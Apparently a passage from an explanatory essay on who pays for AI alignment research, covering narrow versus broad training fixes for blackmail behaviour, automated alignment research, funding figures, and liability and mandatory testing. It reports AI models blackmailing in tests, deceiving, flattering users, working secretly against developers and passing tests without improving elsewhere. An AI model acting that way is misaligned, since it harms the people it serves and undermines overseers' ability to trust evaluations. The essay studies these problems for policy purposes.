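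Anthropic applied the narrow fix to a released product, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by training it on scenarios like the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

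Seven months later, Lindsey's team at the same company wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This conflicts less than it seems to with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some methods generalize much better than others, but on particular tests and mostly with small and medium-sized models. They had no systematic evidence about larger ones, whereas Lindsey's team was describing Anthropic's training more generally. Each team also had a reason for its emphasis, as Kutasov's was presenting methods that Anthropic uses and Lindsey's was explaining why it had moved towards more immediate safety work.

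The effect of commercial demand depends on which kind of fix customers would choose. A customer who complains about blackmail and tests for blackmail sees a rate close to zero with either the narrow or the broad fix. Only a test unlike both the complaint and the training would reveal the difference, and few customers would think to run one. The broad fix did have one commercial advantage, since it needed 28 times less data, but finding it took many rounds of experiments on tests that no customer had asked for.

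How far a fix spreads can also depend on training the customer never sees. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different set of intended values, and then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values.

Failures that researchers can measure well are becoming easier to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents invent training methods for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with their mistakes). Each attempt trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip. The best methods worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

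These results are more encouraging about generalisation than Lindsey's statement, but they cover faults that already have public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues set aside the harder problems, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't say, where an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed. If agents can fix measurable faults in an afternoon, customers' spending on those fixes won't fund many human researchers, and developers don't have to spend the savings on the harder problems.

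### Who pays now

Developers probably spend the most on alignment research, but they don't seem to publish the amounts. Their spending comes out of revenue and investors' money, so customers do contribute indirectly. The published figures are mostly for grants:

| Payer | Amount | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's Alignment Project, with partners | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Alignment research |
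| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 184 grants in 2025 from its AI fund | AI safety and related work |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025 | Grants it directed for donors |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million planned for 2026 | Donations |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million planned | Grants |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | AI safety science |
| Venture investors | About $268 million | Shares in safety start-ups |

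The Alignment Project is the clearest example of public funding for alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026, UK AISI announced the first 60 grants and another £12 million, nearly half of it from OpenAI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* presented the money as a way to encourage public trust in AI, which is similar to the commercial argument. The fund totals about $36 million, a little over 1% of Gartner's forecast for this year's spending on tools that secure AI. OpenAI's share is roughly what the company took in every two hours during the third quarter. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

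The philanthropic figures come mostly from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which describes Coefficient Giving as by far the biggest funder. They overstate spending on alignment because AI safety grants also pay for policy work and training, and some of these funders support unrelated causes. The totals are still far above those of 2020, when the philosopher Toby Ord estimated all spending on reducing AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*.

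The table omits companies that use AI, such as banks and retailers, because there seems to be no published record of one paying for alignment research directly. Some may do so without calling it that. A firm that trains an open-weight model to follow its own policies, as Airbnb did, is doing a kind of alignment work for its own narrow task.

Developers do bring in outside alignment specialists. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, said that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo's team of six will spend four months checking, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI said the programme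 fulfilled commitments under a White House accord, so politics may explain it as well as customer demand does.

### How liability and required testing would change demand

Stricter liability would make harm cost more for a firm that deploys AI, but the firm could respond by keeping its reviewers. In the example, doubling the firm's loss from $5 million to $10 million raises the amount it would pay for the sounder system only from $0.23 million to $0.27 million.

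Making the developer liable would have a much larger effect. A developer can't place reviewers inside its customers' offices, and customers who no longer bore the losses would have little reason to pay for reviewers themselves. With 1,000 customers and no review, the developer's expected liability would be $500 million at 10% risk and $100 million at 2%. Improving the model enough to reduce the risk from 10% to 2% would therefore save it $400 million, compared with the $232 million at most that it could charge customers for the improvement. The developer might also raise its prices, refuse risky customers or write contracts that pass the losses back to customers. The law would have to prevent such contracts to preserve the incentive.

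Holding developers liable after the fact does little to prevent harms too large for them to pay for. Required testing could reduce the risk before harm occurs and show buyers which models are better. But developers would aim to pass whatever test the law required, and Anthropic's blackmail results show how a model can pass a test without improving much elsewhere.

The timing of the tests matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies may also use a model internally long before they sell it, and tests of the finished version miss anything that goes wrong in that time. Apollo wants assessors to have the same access as employees. Apollo would get work from such a rule, but its argument about timing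 holds regardless.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's programme doesn't give assessors that much access, although Sam Altman had promised it in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect what readers can judge.

A testing law would also have to settle who chooses and pays the assessors. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects that many of the organisations offering to do this work grew on money from the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety research, and that their staff and board members move between them and the AI companies. Guidelight's chief executive, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties don't show that any assessment was wrong, and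 few people have the necessary skills. A regulator could charge developers a fee and assign the assessors itself, so that a lab couldn't drop one for reporting unfavourable results. Some of the fee could pay for developing tests that a model can't easily recognise as tests.
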